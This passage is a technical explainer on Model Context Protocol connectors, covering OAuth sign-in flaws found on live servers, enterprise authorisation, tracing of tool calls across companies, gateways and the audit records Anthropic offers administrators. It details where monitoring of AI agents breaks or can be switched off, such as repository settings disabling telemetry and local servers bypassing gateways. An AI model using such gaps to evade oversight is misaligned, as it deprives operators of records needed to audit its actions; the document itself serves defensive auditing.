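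The protection depends on honest authorisation servers including the `iss` field in their responses. If a response arrives without `iss`, the client must reject it if the server has advertised that it sends the field, and proceeds if the server has not. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version.

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires clients to register again when a service moves to a new authorisation server, and forbids them from reusing the old server's credentials. The same revision deprecated dynamic registration, which remains available for older authorisation servers.

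### What researchers found on live servers

In May 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported how sign-in works in practice in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each one an MCP handshake, which confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of the confirmed servers and found one false positive.

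Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The first figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The figures count network endpoints rather than operators. In the subset the team later filtered by hand, 387 of 1,118 entries were redundant, for instance because one deployment ran as several copies.

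Zhou and colleagues then tested the OAuth sign-in. They considered only the 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, since they would have had to register with each of the others manually. They removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, 316 behind strict enterprise access controls and some others, which left 119. They connected to these from Copilot in Visual Studio Code, recorded the sign-in traffic, ran passive checks and sent altered requests. They confirmed every reported flaw by hand.

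| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Sign-in works without PKCE, or with a weakened form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The server doesn't strictly check the return address | 28 |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The connector omits PKCE when it signs in to another service | 12 |
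| An attacker can alter the return address during that second sign-in | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| The protection against forged sign-in requests is missing or predictable | 3 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The paper gives a total of 325, though its counts by type add up to 335. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's connection, generally by persuading the user to open a link and approve a request. The team did not take over any real users' accounts. It reported the flaws to the affected companies, and nine vulnerabilities now have entries in the public CVE catalogue.

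The finding about dynamic registration can't be extended to MCP servers in general, because the sample includes only servers that allow it. The sample also leaves out servers behind enterprise controls, which may well be better protected, and a demonstration server counts as much as a connector with a million users. High flaw rates are not unique to MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 general OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed.

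The PKCE result is more worrying. Attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the providers that supported it in the earlier test. The samples differ, so the gap may not be exact, but MCP had required clients to use PKCE for more than a year. PKCE gives a client little protection if the server also accepts requests without it, because an attacker can leave it out. Authorisation servers can fix this by refusing requests without PKCE.

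### When the employer decides

Under the standard rules, each of the shop's employees connects their own accounts. The shop has no central record of who connected what, and it has to cancel each connection separately when someone leaves. An employee can also link a personal account to a work assistant by mistake.

Enterprise-managed authorisation, an optional extension to MCP, lets the employer's identity provider, the system staff already use to sign in to work applications, decide who may use which connectors. Parecki proposed it in June 2025, and the Model Context Protocol project declared it stable a year later. The support worker signs in to the assistant with her work account. The client then asks the identity provider for access to the tracker, and the provider checks the shop's policy, which may specify which groups can use which connectors. If the policy allows access, the provider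 issues a short-lived signed statement. The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes its content as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The client exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token at the tracker's authorisation server, and the support worker never sees a consent screen for the tracker.

At launch in June 2026, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Claude and Visual Studio Code supported the extension, and so did seven connector makers, including Linear, Atlassian and Figma. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, one customer described giving 2,000 employees their connectors this way. Anthropic offered it as a beta to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Administrators on those plans can also require a connector to accept only work identities.

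When someone's access is withdrawn at the identity provider, the provider can refuse to issue new statements at once. But the client can keep using the access token it already holds directly with the tracker until the token expires, unless the tracker checks for cancellation by some other means. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* guide therefore seems to go too far in saying that withdrawal takes effect immediately across all clients. Anthropic more cautiously recommends shorter token lifetimes so that a former employee's access expires quickly.

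The project also promises a single auditable trail across all connectors. The identity provider can record each decision to grant access, which is more than most employers have now. It doesn't record the tool calls, because these go straight from the client to the connector. The trail could show that the support worker's assistant was allowed to reach the tracker on the morning of the complaint, but the shop would need other records to learn that the assistant opened a ticket.

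### The user's rights or a separate account

The shop can let the assistant act with each employee's own rights or give it a service account, an account that belongs to a piece of software. OAuth supports both. The sign-in sequence above produces a token that identifies the support worker. With another method, called client credentials, an application gets a token in its own name and no user signs in. The March 2025 specification gave checking a store's stock as a suitable use for this method, since the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

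An assistant acting as the user can't open anything that she can't open herself. That may still be too much access under the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its task requires. The support worker may be able to read and edit years of tickets, while this task only requires creating one. Scopes can restrict the assistant's access further if the tracker company has defined them finely enough. Bil Harmer, a chief information security officer quoted by Anthropic, said that without suitable controls, people who wanted to use the database service Supabase through Claude had to be an owner of the organisation's account or rely on personal access tokens handed out to the team.

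A service account can have much narrower permissions than any employee's account. The shop could create one that can only open tickets for the billing team. But if the whole staff shares one account, it needs enough access for everyone's tasks. If a manager uses the assistant to read confidential complaints, the account needs permission to read them. The tracker can't distinguish the manager's request from a trainee's, so the software in front of it would have to check who is asking.

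The two arrangements leave different names in the tracker's log. If the assistant acts as the support worker, the log can include her name. The tracker company could also record the client ID to show that she acted through an assistant, but MCP doesn't require it to. Without the client ID, a ticket she typed herself looks the same in the log as one the model wrote. In the dispute over the shopper's address, the change would appear under the support worker's name even if the model had added the address on its own.

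With a service account, the log would show that software opened the ticket but not who asked for it. To find out, the shop would have to match the time of the call against the assistant provider's records, which gets harder when several people use the assistant at once. If several programs share the account's key, the log may not show which program made the call either.

Requests are harder to trace when a connector is built by someone other than the service's owner. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 signed in to another service. That service may receive the user's account and the connector's fixed client ID, but not the identity of the assistant that made the original request. Zhou and colleagues also cite research by Huang and others, who found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. One employee's request could then run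 with a colleague's rights and appear under the colleague's name.

A better record would name both the person and the assistant. Zhou and colleagues describe a proposal by South and others to extend OAuth with separate credentials for AI agents, so that each token shows who delegated what to which agent. They also cite the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, which considers the problem of agents passing part of their authority to other agents unsolved. Enterprise-managed authorisation already covers the simple case, because its signed statement identifies both the user and the client. The tracker company then has to match that user to the right account in its own system and decide whether to log both names.

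## Following one tool call across several companies' systems

The tracker's log can show that the support worker's account opened a ticket at 10:42, but not which email search came just before. Distributed tracing connects the two events by attaching one shared identifier to the records each company keeps while handling a request. Engineers developed the technique for websites whose pages depend on many separate programs. In their conference talk *The State of MCP Observability*, Volkov and Eckel (2025) argued that an assistant with MCP tools is just another system of that kind.

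### How separate records become one trace

When the support worker sends her message, the host generates a random trace identifier and starts a span for the whole request. Each later step gets its own span, which stores the trace identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. A span also stores a name, a start time, a duration, a status and any extra details, called attributes. Spans can reach the database in any order because the software there uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

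A program can easily keep track of its own current span. When it calls another company's server, it has to send the identifiers along with the request. In MCP they travel in the `_meta` field:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, and has four parts:

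| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | The version of the format |
| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The trace identifier, which every span in the trace shares |
| `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The identifier of the span that made this call |
| `01` | A flag showing that the caller may be recording this trace |

The tracker's server reads this value, starts its own span under the same trace identifier and records the client's span as the parent. If the server then calls a separate database service, it sends the same trace identifier but puts its own span's identifier in the third part. Grafana's *Observability (metrics, tracing, and logs)*, a guide to the monitoring company's MCP server, explains that if a server forwards the value unchanged, the next service attaches its span to the original caller, and the server no longer appears between them in the trace.

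Two optional fields can accompany `traceparent`. The `tracestate` field holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds named values, such as a conversation identifier. Each service can pass baggage to the next, so a host that puts an employee's name there may disclose the name to companies the employee has never heard of.

MCP's rules for these fields come from SEP-414, a change proposal that Cole (2025) opened in April 2025. Several development kits, including the one for C#, already sent trace identifiers this way. But names in `_meta` normally need a prefix under MCP's conventions, and according to the Model Context Protocol proposal, some developers might add one here. If one kit wrote `traceparent` and another wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, neither could read the other's identifiers and the trace would split. The July 2026 specification therefore reserves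 the three unprefixed names as an exception. It specifies the format of the values but doesn't require anyone to send them.

Web software usually carries `traceparent` in an HTTP header. A local MCP server has no HTTP headers because it exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output, so `_meta` is the only place that works for both local and remote servers. Some software, such as Grafana's server, reads both. There, the header sets the parent of the web request's span, and `_meta`, if it holds a value, sets the parent of the tool's span. If a gateway updates only the header, its span could be on a side branch of the trace, with the tool's span attached directly to the client's. Someone reading that trace might wrongly conclude that the call had bypassed the gateway.

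### Finding a slow or failed step

With invented timings, a full trace of the furniture shop's request might look like this:

```text
Step                                        Start   Duration
Answer the support worker's request         0.0 s   9.8 s
├─ Model turn 1: writes the email search    0.0 s   1.6 s
├─ Client calls the email search tool       1.6 s   0.7 s
│  └─ Email server handles the call         1.7 s   0.5 s
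│     └─ Mail index runs the search         1.8 s   0.3 s
├─ Model turn 2: writes the ticket          2.3 s   2.2 s
├─ Client calls create_ticket               4.5 s   4.1 s
│  └─ Tracker server handles the call       4.6 s   3.9 s
│     ├─ Tracker checks permission          4.6 s   0.1 s
│     └─ Database saves the ticket          4.7 s   3.7 s
└─ Model turn 3: writes the answer          8.6 s   1.2 s
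```

The support worker waited 9.8 seconds. The ticket call took 4.1 of those seconds, including 3.7 for the database to save the ticket, so the tracker company should check its database first. If the server's span had lasted only 0.3 seconds within the same 4.1-second call, the delay would have been between the client and the server, perhaps in the network or a gateway. Without spans from the tracker company, the shop would know only that the call took 4.1 seconds.

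Durations are more reliable than start times in these traces because each machine timestamps its spans with its own clock. If the tracker's clock is half a second behind the client's, the tracker's server will appear to have started work before the client called it.

Traces can also reveal tool errors, which web monitoring tends to miss. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official Python development kit marks the server's span as failed when a tool returns an error, so a search for failed spans would find it. If the tracker reports success even though its database failed to save the ticket, the client's and server's spans would both look successful, and only the database span could show the failure.

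A trace can also link calls that would otherwise look unrelated. Since July 2026, a client that loses its connection before the reply is complete must resend the request under a new request number, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agents running on the server-management system Kubernetes, recommends keeping the same trace identifier across retries. An engineer who found two identical tickets could then see that both came from one message by the support worker.

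### Shared names for the contents of spans

If the email company stores a tool's name under `tool` and the tracker company stores it under `function`, a single search won't find both. OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the contents of spans and metrics. For the call that creates the ticket, the main attributes would be:

| Attribute | Value for the ticket call |
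|---|---|
| `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `create_ticket` |
| `jsonrpc.request.id` | `7` |
| `mcp.protocol.version` | `2026-07-28` |
| `mcp.session.id` | Absent, because the protocol no longer has sessions |
| `error.type` | Absent unless the call fails |

The conventions build a span's name from the method and its target, as in `tools/call create_ticket`. The client and the server each produce a span with that name, and a field for the kind of span tells them apart. Some software uses other names. The tracing that Kludex (2026) proposed in March for the official Python kit had span names such as `MCP send tools/call my_tool` and `MCP handle tools/call my_tool`. Because names vary, searching by attribute is safer than searching by name.

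OpenTelemetry's *McpIncubatingMetrics* also defines four metrics, all of them durations. `mcp.client.operation.duration` runs from when the sender issues a request until it receives the response, and `mcp.server.operation.duration` runs from when the receiver gets the request until it sends the result. If the client duration rises while the server duration stays level, the problem probably lies between the two companies. The other two metrics measure session length, one from the client's side and one from the server's.

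Metrics can't hold as much detail as spans, because every new combination of labels creates another series of numbers to store. Grafana labels its duration metric with the tool's name, but only the span records which data source the call used. For some arguments, Grafana's server groups any value outside a fixed list under `other`. The same split between metrics and spans would suit the tracker company. A metric would show that creating tickets has become slow, and spans would show which tickets were affected.

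These conventions aren't final. Their status is "Development", and according to OpenTelemetry's PHP documentation, experimental names may change or disappear. According to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI software company TrueFoundry, the project moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP into a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August. A company that keeps traces for years should record which version of the conventions it used, or later searches may miss records that use the old names.

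The monitoring fields for sessions are already out of date. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, which previously documented the attributes, lists `mcp.session.id` and the old `initialize` handshake, and its example protocol version is from June 2025. Grafana's server still has a metric for session length. These fields are useful only for connections that use older versions of MCP.

The trace identifier can replace the session identifier for calls that belong to one user request. To link requests across a whole conversation, the host must also supply a conversation identifier. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a code library that reads `gen_ai.conversation.id` from the baggage and copies it onto MCP spans. The tracker company could then tell which of the support worker's three open chats each call came from. This works only if the host sends the identifier, and the library's page lists no other published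 packages that use it.

### Why MCP's own logging feature is on its way out

With protocol logging, the client sets a minimum severity, such as "warning", and the server sends it messages at that level or above. The tracker could use this to report slow database responses to the assistant.

In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) proposed phasing out the protocol's logging feature because better tools already existed. A local server can write messages to standard error, an output channel that programs have long used for this purpose, and any server can use OpenTelemetry. Keeping a third method in the protocol gave client and server developers more to build and maintain, for little benefit. Van Gent argued that roots and sampling had low adoption, but gave no usage figures for logging.

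The old messages were also hard to combine with other records. groundcover, which sells monitoring software, notes that log messages were not naturally linked to spans, and that reading them required building tools specifically for MCP. With OpenTelemetry, a log entry can include the IDs of its trace and span. Grafana's server adds these automatically, so an engineer can go directly from a slow ticket call to the warnings the server logged during it.

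Protocol logging sent the tracker's messages to the assistant, but OpenTelemetry sends them wherever the tracker company chooses, usually to its own database. The shop therefore loses one possible source of information about remote connectors. That source was never dependable, because the tracker company decided what to write and could send nothing.

### Recording in the host, at a gateway or in the server

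A company can record tool calls at three points, and each gives a different view of the same ticket.

| | Host | Gateway | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can record | The user's message, the tool definitions, the model's output, and the calls and results for every connector | The calls and results that pass through it, and any calls it refuses | The request as it arrived, the account behind it, and the work inside the service |
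| What it misses | Work inside the servers, and calls from other assistants | The conversation, local servers, and work inside remote servers | The conversation, calls to other connectors, and calls that a gateway refused |
| If it is faulty or dishonest | The link between the request and the calls may be lost or false | Calls may stop, pass unchecked or go unrecorded | A reply or span may report success for work that failed, or leave out extra work |

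Only the host's records can show that the support worker asked for a ticket, that the model read the complaint before creating it, and, if the assistant asked for her approval, that she gave it. If those records are missing or wrong, the shop can still ask the email and tracker companies for theirs, but it will have trouble showing that the two calls were part of the same request.

Monitoring data from a host on an employee's computer also depends on that computer's settings. Anthropic warns that a code repository's settings can turn off a category of Claude Code's monitoring data unless an administrator, or whoever starts the program, has already set that option. A developer could stop sending logs just by working in a repository with such a setting. Employers that rely on these records need to lock the settings centrally and watch for computers that stop sending them.

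The server has the best evidence of what happened to the tracker's data. It can record the permission check, the database write and any calls to further services. But its maker controls the software that writes the record. A dishonest maker could build a connector that creates the ticket, copies the complaint somewhere else and produces a span only for the ticket. The host's record would not expose this, because the host receives only the reply.

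Comparing the assistant provider's records with the tracker company's can reveal problems that one set alone would not show. If the assistant provider recorded a ticket call and the tracker company has no trace of it, either the call never arrived or the tracker company failed to record it. If the tracker company has a record of a call that the assistant provider does not, someone may have used the token outside the assistant. Trace identifiers make these comparisons quick, but they do not prove where a call came from, because MCP has no way to verify them and any client can send any value in the right format. Whether someone could have altered the records afterwards is a separate problem for an audit.

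### The case for a gateway

The shop runs neither the assistant nor the connectors, so a gateway may be the only recording point it can control. One gateway can cover several assistants and connectors and write all its records in one format. It can record a call's arguments even if the connector maker shares nothing, and block a call before any data leaves.

In an example from Kube Agentic Networking, an agent tries to delete a customer's data. The gateway receives the call and starts a span, with child spans for the permission check and the audit entry. The check finds that the user's role doesn't allow deletion, so the gateway returns the web status code 403 and the server never receives the call. The gateway's span lasts 17 milliseconds, including 15 for the check. These timings are only illustrative, since the client's span lasts 12 milliseconds and so ends before the gateway has finished.

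The proposal records the decision separately from whether the check worked. In this example the action is `deny` and the outcome is `success`, meaning that the check worked and denied the call. An outcome of `failure` would mean that the check itself had gone wrong. The span also records which rule produced the decision. If no rule allowed the call, the gateway records `default-deny` and marks it as built-in behaviour, so an administrator can tell a deliberate ban from a missing permission.

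In a second example, a gateway blocks an email that contains a social security number and a credit card number. The check's spans record the types of data found and the argument that held them, but not the numbers themselves. The shop could likewise record that a ticket's description contained a home address without storing another copy of the address. That record would be useful in the shopper's dispute, although its reliability would depend on how accurately the gateway recognises addresses.

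Kube Agentic Networking also proposes carrying user and agent identifiers in baggage, so that each record could show both who delegated the task and which software carried it out. Under the proposal, gateways would use these identifiers to decide permissions and usage limits. This is safe only if the gateway sets the identifiers itself or checks them against the access token, because a client could otherwise name a different user.

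Local servers are the biggest gap. A local server and its host exchange messages on the employee's laptop, so a gateway on the network never receives them. If the server then contacts the tracker over the internet, the request may look like traffic from any other program. The employer can block local servers on the computers it manages, or run recording software on each computer.

Claude Code doesn't pass its monitoring settings to the local MCP servers it starts, so an administrator must configure each server separately, even after telling Claude Code where to send its records. Even then, some records may be missing. For example, Grafana's server can export traces and logs when it runs locally, but not metrics.

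Calls to remote connectors can also bypass a gateway. A web-based assistant's client may run on the assistant provider's machines and call the tracker directly from there, without going through the shop's network. The shop can ensure that these calls pass through a gateway only if the assistant lets it enter the gateway's address in place of the connector's and employees can't add the connector's original address themselves.

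A gateway is also another system that can fail. If it does, the shop has to choose between losing its connectors and letting calls through unchecked. Grafana faces a similar choice in its server, which checks database queries that might use too many resources. When the check is inconclusive, the server runs the query and counts it separately. Grafana points out that a low number of blocked queries is reassuring only if this other count is also low. The same is true of a gateway that lets calls through when its checks fail.

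A gateway that reads full requests also handles employees' access tokens and the contents of their calls, so an attacker who broke into it could gain access to many accounts at once. A small company with two connectors from well-known makers may reasonably decide that the host's records are enough. A gateway is easier to justify for an employer with several assistants and dozens of connectors, which would otherwise have to collect records from each one.

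### Where a trace breaks

Most traces of connector use will not show what happens inside the connector's server. Volkov and Eckel distinguish servers that the assistant's developer controls from those run by someone else, such as GitHub or Stripe. The trace can include every step inside a server the developer controls, but for anyone else's server it contains a single span showing that a call went out and how long it took.

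MCP doesn't solve this, because `_meta` carries the trace's identifiers to the server but doesn't return the server's spans. The tracker company would still have to share those spans, and it has reason to refuse because they could reveal how its systems work or include other customers' details. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, describes separate traces for the client and server as the default and recommends them when different teams manage the two.

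The identifier is useful even when the companies don't share spans. If the tracker company stores it, the shop can quote it in a support request, and the tracker's engineers can find that exact call without searching by account and time. The shop can do this only if the assistant's dashboards or exports show the identifier.

Storing every span is expensive, so many companies use sampling, which keeps a fraction of traces and discards the rest entirely. If the assistant provider and the two connector makers each kept a random 10% of requests independently, all three would keep the same request only about once in a thousand requests. The flag at the end of `traceparent` is meant to prevent this by indicating whether the caller has chosen to record the trace. Servers that follow the flag would keep the same 10%, but a server can ignore it.

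Another approach is to wait until a request ends and keep only the traces that were slow or contained errors. This works well for debugging but badly for disputes. The ticket with the shopper's address took a normal amount of time and caused no error, so this sampling would probably discard its trace.

Identifiers can also get lost on the way. How well the official development kits handle them varies:

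- In version 2 of the Python kit, the client adds the identifiers and the server reads them without any work by the developer. For version 1, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to modify private parts of the kit to make the server's spans join the trace.
- The Ruby kit passes the identifiers through untouched, but Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* leaves it to the developer to connect them to a tracing system.

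Even with the newer Python kit, the server records no spans until its operator installs and configures software to collect them. If a request arrives without identifiers, the server attaches its span to whatever span is already active on the server, as Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry* explains. The tracker would then have a record of the ticket, but nothing in that record would connect it to the shop's trace.

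The trace can also break before the first tool call. Suppose the shop's own software opens Claude Code as part of a longer job and supplies a trace identifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts the identifier only when another program runs Claude Code through Anthropic's agent development kit or in non-interactive mode. In an interactive session, it ignores the identifier, so the job and the assistant's work would appear as two traces.

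A trace can include every tool call without including the text sent to or returned by the tools. The standard attributes include a tool's name but not its arguments, so they would show that `create_ticket` ran but not whether the description included an address. Fiddler, a monitoring company, notes that Claude Code's traces contain tool inputs and outputs only if someone turns this on. In contrast, *opentelemetry-instrumentation-mcp 0.60.0* (George, 2026) describes an add-on for the Python kit that stores prompts and the model's output in spans unless the developer turns this off. A company that says it traces MCP calls may therefore be keeping customers' emails or only tool names.

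A compromise is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Kube Agentic Networking suggests this for prompts. If the shop still has the original complaint, it can hash it again to confirm that the model received exactly that text. It can't recover a deleted complaint from the hash. For short, predictable text such as a postcode, hashing gives little privacy, because someone could compute the hash of every possible postcode and look for a match.

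### Why the model made the call

In the furniture shop's trace, `create_ticket` comes straight after the model's second turn, which shows that the model wrote the call and the client then sent it. If the trace includes the full text, it also shows that the shopper's address was in the email before it appeared in the ticket's description.

The trace doesn't show why the model copied the address. The model may have treated it as useful for a refund, followed a field description in the tracker's tool definition, or responded to a sentence in the email itself. All of that text was in its context, and a span has no field that records which part led the model to copy the address. An investigator could run the same request again without the email's last sentence and see whether the address still appears. This test requires many runs, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. It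 also requires the same version of the model and an exact copy of everything it originally read.

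## What AI products show connector makers, administrators and users

Someone investigating the furniture shop's ticket would want the support worker's request, both tool calls and both results. The assistant provider handles all of these and decides how much to show others. For Claude, Anthropic gives connector makers statistics and lets administrators on some plans download the text of tool calls. Users see little beyond their own conversations. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google set their own rules for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, so an employer that uses those assistants should check what their records contain.

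### A dashboard for connector makers

Anthropic launched its dashboard for connector makers as a public beta on 8 June 2026. To open it, someone at the tracker company needs an Admin or Owner role on a Claude Team or Enterprise plan. Enterprise Owners can also give colleagues access through a custom role. The dashboard covers only calls from Claude products to remote servers listed in Anthropic's directory. A tracker company with many ChatGPT users will therefore find more calls in its own logs than on the dashboard, and the maker of an unlisted connector gets no figures.

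Anthropic calculates the figures once a day, and they can lag by up to 24 hours. Each measure has its own definition and period:

| Measure | What it counts | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory rank | Claude accounts that sent the server any MCP message, even if they never finished signing in | 30 days | Nothing else from Claude |
| Used a tool | Claude accounts that made at least one tool call | 30 days | People who only connected or looked at the list of tools |
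| Tool calls | Requests to run a tool, including retries and requests refused over sign-in problems | 30 days | Other protocol messages |
| Error rate | The share of those calls that failed as requests or returned a tool error | 30 days, with a breakdown for 1, 7 and 30 days | Refusals over sign-in problems, though these stay in the total |
| Usage by product | Calls, error rate and latency for products such as Claude Code | 7 days | Products with fewer than 50 calls, products outside a fixed list, and Anthropic's own monitoring |
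| Usage by tool | Calls and error rates for the 15 most-used tools | 7 days | Tools with fewer than 5 calls |

Directory rank also counts people who tried to connect and failed, so a connector with a broken sign-in page could still rank highly. The "Used a tool" figure is a better guide to how many people the connector serves.

The error rate can make a connector look more reliable than it is. Suppose Claude sends the tracker 1,000 calls in a month. The tracker rejects 400 because the users' tokens have expired, and 60 of the other 600 fail. The dashboard would show an error rate of 6%, although 10% of the calls that got past sign-in failed and 46% of all calls were rejected or failed.

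The dashboard also has a health badge, which summarises the server's recent reliability but counts errors differently from the error rate. It counts request errors, including sign-in refusals, but not errors that a tool reports in its result. If every attempt to open a ticket failed because the tracker had no team called "billing", the error rate would be 100% and the badge could still look healthy. If hundreds of sign-in tokens expired at once, the badge could worsen while the error rate stayed level or fell. A connector maker should therefore read the badge alongside the error breakdown, which separates tool errors from request errors and lists the most common types.

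Latency, the time a call takes, appears as three percentiles. A p50 of one second means that half of the calls finished within a second. The p95 and p99 are the same measure for 95% and 99% of calls. The tracker took 3.9 seconds to create the support worker's ticket. One call in twenty might normally take that long, and the p50 would not show it.

The call counts for each product won't add up to the 30-day total of tool calls, because they cover only a week and leave out small products and Anthropic's monitoring traffic. The seven-day row of the error breakdown is a fairer comparison, but it may not match either. Some connectors have users but appear to have no calls, because Anthropic measures calls, errors and latency at a proxy for HTTP traffic. A connector that people reach only over WebSocket, an older type of connection, therefore gets a user count and a rank but none of the other figures.

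Anthropic doesn't explain why it hides small numbers. One reason may be that an error rate based on three calls means little. Another could be that small counts can expose what one person did, but the limits would do little to protect privacy. They are based on the number of calls rather than the number of people, so five calls by a single employee are enough to produce a row for a tool.

### When the fault is the assistant provider's

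Anthropic acknowledges that a high error rate on a single product may come from its own client software. If calls to the tracker fail from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, but work from every other Claude product, the tracker's server may not be at fault. The breakdown by product lets a connector maker check for this pattern before its engineers look for a fault in their own code.

*Elevated error rate establishing new connections to Claude.ai connectors* (Anthropic, 2026) records a fault on Anthropic's side on 3 February. It affected only claude.ai and lasted about two hours from the first notice. People who couldn't connect would have made no tool calls, so a fault like this could leave a connector's error rate unchanged and appear only as a drop in use.

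On 9 April some connectors had higher error rates across claude.ai, the Claude API, Claude Code and Cowork, according to Anthropic's *Elevated Connector Error Rates* (2026). Anthropic applied a fix and closed the incident 40 minutes after the first notice. It didn't publish a cause for either incident. Comparing products would have helped little in April, because a fault that affects several Claude products at once looks much like a fault in the server. Because the figures are calculated daily, a connector maker would also have learned of the incident sooner from its own logs or Anthropic's status page.

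When a connector fails in only one product, the connector maker can also be at fault. If a connector's registered address redirects to a different host, claude.ai follows the redirect but drops the access token for security reasons. The new host then refuses the request, and the user sees a message that authorisation failed. Anthropic says this is why developers often report that their connector works in Claude Code but not in claude.ai. Correcting the registered address fixes the problem.

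### What administrators can retrieve

The furniture shop's administrators want to know what their own staff did, so a directory rank is of no use to them. Anthropic offers them several records with very different contents.

An audit-log export covers the past 180 days and is available only to Enterprise organisations. Each entry gives the time and the event, plus the person, IP address and device when Anthropic has them. Anthropic's list of events includes signing in, uploading a file and creating a conversation, but not tool calls. The export could show that the support worker started a chat on the morning of the complaint, but it would not show the email search or the ticket. It leaves out the titles and contents of chats, although the entry for renaming a conversation has a field for the new name.

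The Compliance API goes much further, letting an organisation's software download records from Anthropic. It has one part for events and another for content. The event part, the Activity Feed, makes new events available within a minute and keeps them for six years. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the feed contains no prompts or model responses. It does cover some decisions about connectors. Anthropic lists an event for an administrator approving or dismissing members' requests to enable a connector, so if the support worker had to ask for the tracker, the shop could find out who agreed.

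The shop needs the content part to see the text of tool calls. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes how this part works for Cowork, Claude Code and several other products. Anthropic reconstructs each transcript from the requests that reach its models, so nobody has to install anything on employees' computers. If the support worker had used Cowork, the transcript would contain her request, the search terms, the text of the complaint, the new ticket's title and description, the tracker's reply and Claude's answer.

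The transcript leaves out the tool definitions, the system prompt (the standing instructions the application gives the model) and the model's reasoning. An administrator therefore couldn't tell from the transcript whether the tracker's own description of the ticket form had called for an address. The transcript also replaces images and PDFs with placeholders. By default, the API cuts each tool input and each piece of a result to 10,000 bytes, roughly 10,000 characters of English, and marks the cut. An administrator who wants a whole long email thread can request up to about a megabyte.

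Connector calls are easy to find in Cowork and Claude Code transcripts because each tool's name includes the name of its server. Claude Science, an application for researchers, instead calls connectors from inside code that the model writes. A search by tool name would miss those calls, so monitoring software has to search the code. The transcript shows a call's result only if the code printed it.

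In Claude's new unified experience, which combines chat with Cowork, the API returns tool inputs and outputs for work that Claude does in the cloud, though coverage of these chats is still in beta. Anthropic's *Messages* reference lists a field for the address of the MCP server behind a tool result, which would help tell two connectors apart if both had a tool called `search`. When a user deletes a chat, the API still lists it but can no longer return its contents, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. By contrast, Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years unless the organisation has set its own period.

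Only an Enterprise organisation's Primary Owner, its most senior account holder, can switch on the Compliance API. Anthropic can't add events or local transcripts from before it was switched on. In an administrators' course, Anthropic therefore advises switching it on before staff get access, and warns that a record nobody reviews "isn't actually a control". Many organisations pass the data to a security company, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens that accept it. Monitoring could therefore send the shopper's complaint to one more company.

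Software companies that build their own products on Claude get much less data from the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) describes a version for them that records logins, new API keys and file downloads, but not exchanges with the model. Anthropic says the version for US government customers also returns administrative events without conversation content.

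### Live events from agent products

A transcript is useful after something has gone wrong. For alerts, Cowork and Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry events in real time to a collector that the organization runs. Team plans also have this option for Cowork, although they don't have the Compliance API.

The Cowork event for each finished tool call records whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the size of the result in bytes. Anthropic's *Monitoring* reference also lists a field for how the call got permission, with separate values for a one-time approval by the user, a permanent approval by the user and a rule in the settings. All events that follow from one message have the same prompt identifier, which the shop can use to connect the email search with the ticket.

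Current versions of Claude Desktop send only metadata by default. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that events include the names of the MCP server and its tool only if an administrator turns on the capture of tool details. Without those names, an organization might know that a tool ran for four seconds but not whose connector it was. The setting also adds shortened tool arguments, such as a ticket's description. Cowork's events never contain the text of a result.

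The setting doesn't apply to sessions started on the web or in the mobile app, which send only metadata. Some older versions of Claude Desktop send prompts, answers and tool inputs unless the administrator has turned this off. The metadata always includes employees' email addresses and the paths of folders they connect, so it isn't anonymous, and a folder name can reveal a client or a medical condition.

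Cloud sessions send their events from Anthropic's servers, so they need a collector with a suitable public web address. Anthropic lets administrators save an unsuitable address, and sessions on employees' computers can still use it. The administrator would then see events arriving and might not notice that all the events from cloud sessions were missing.

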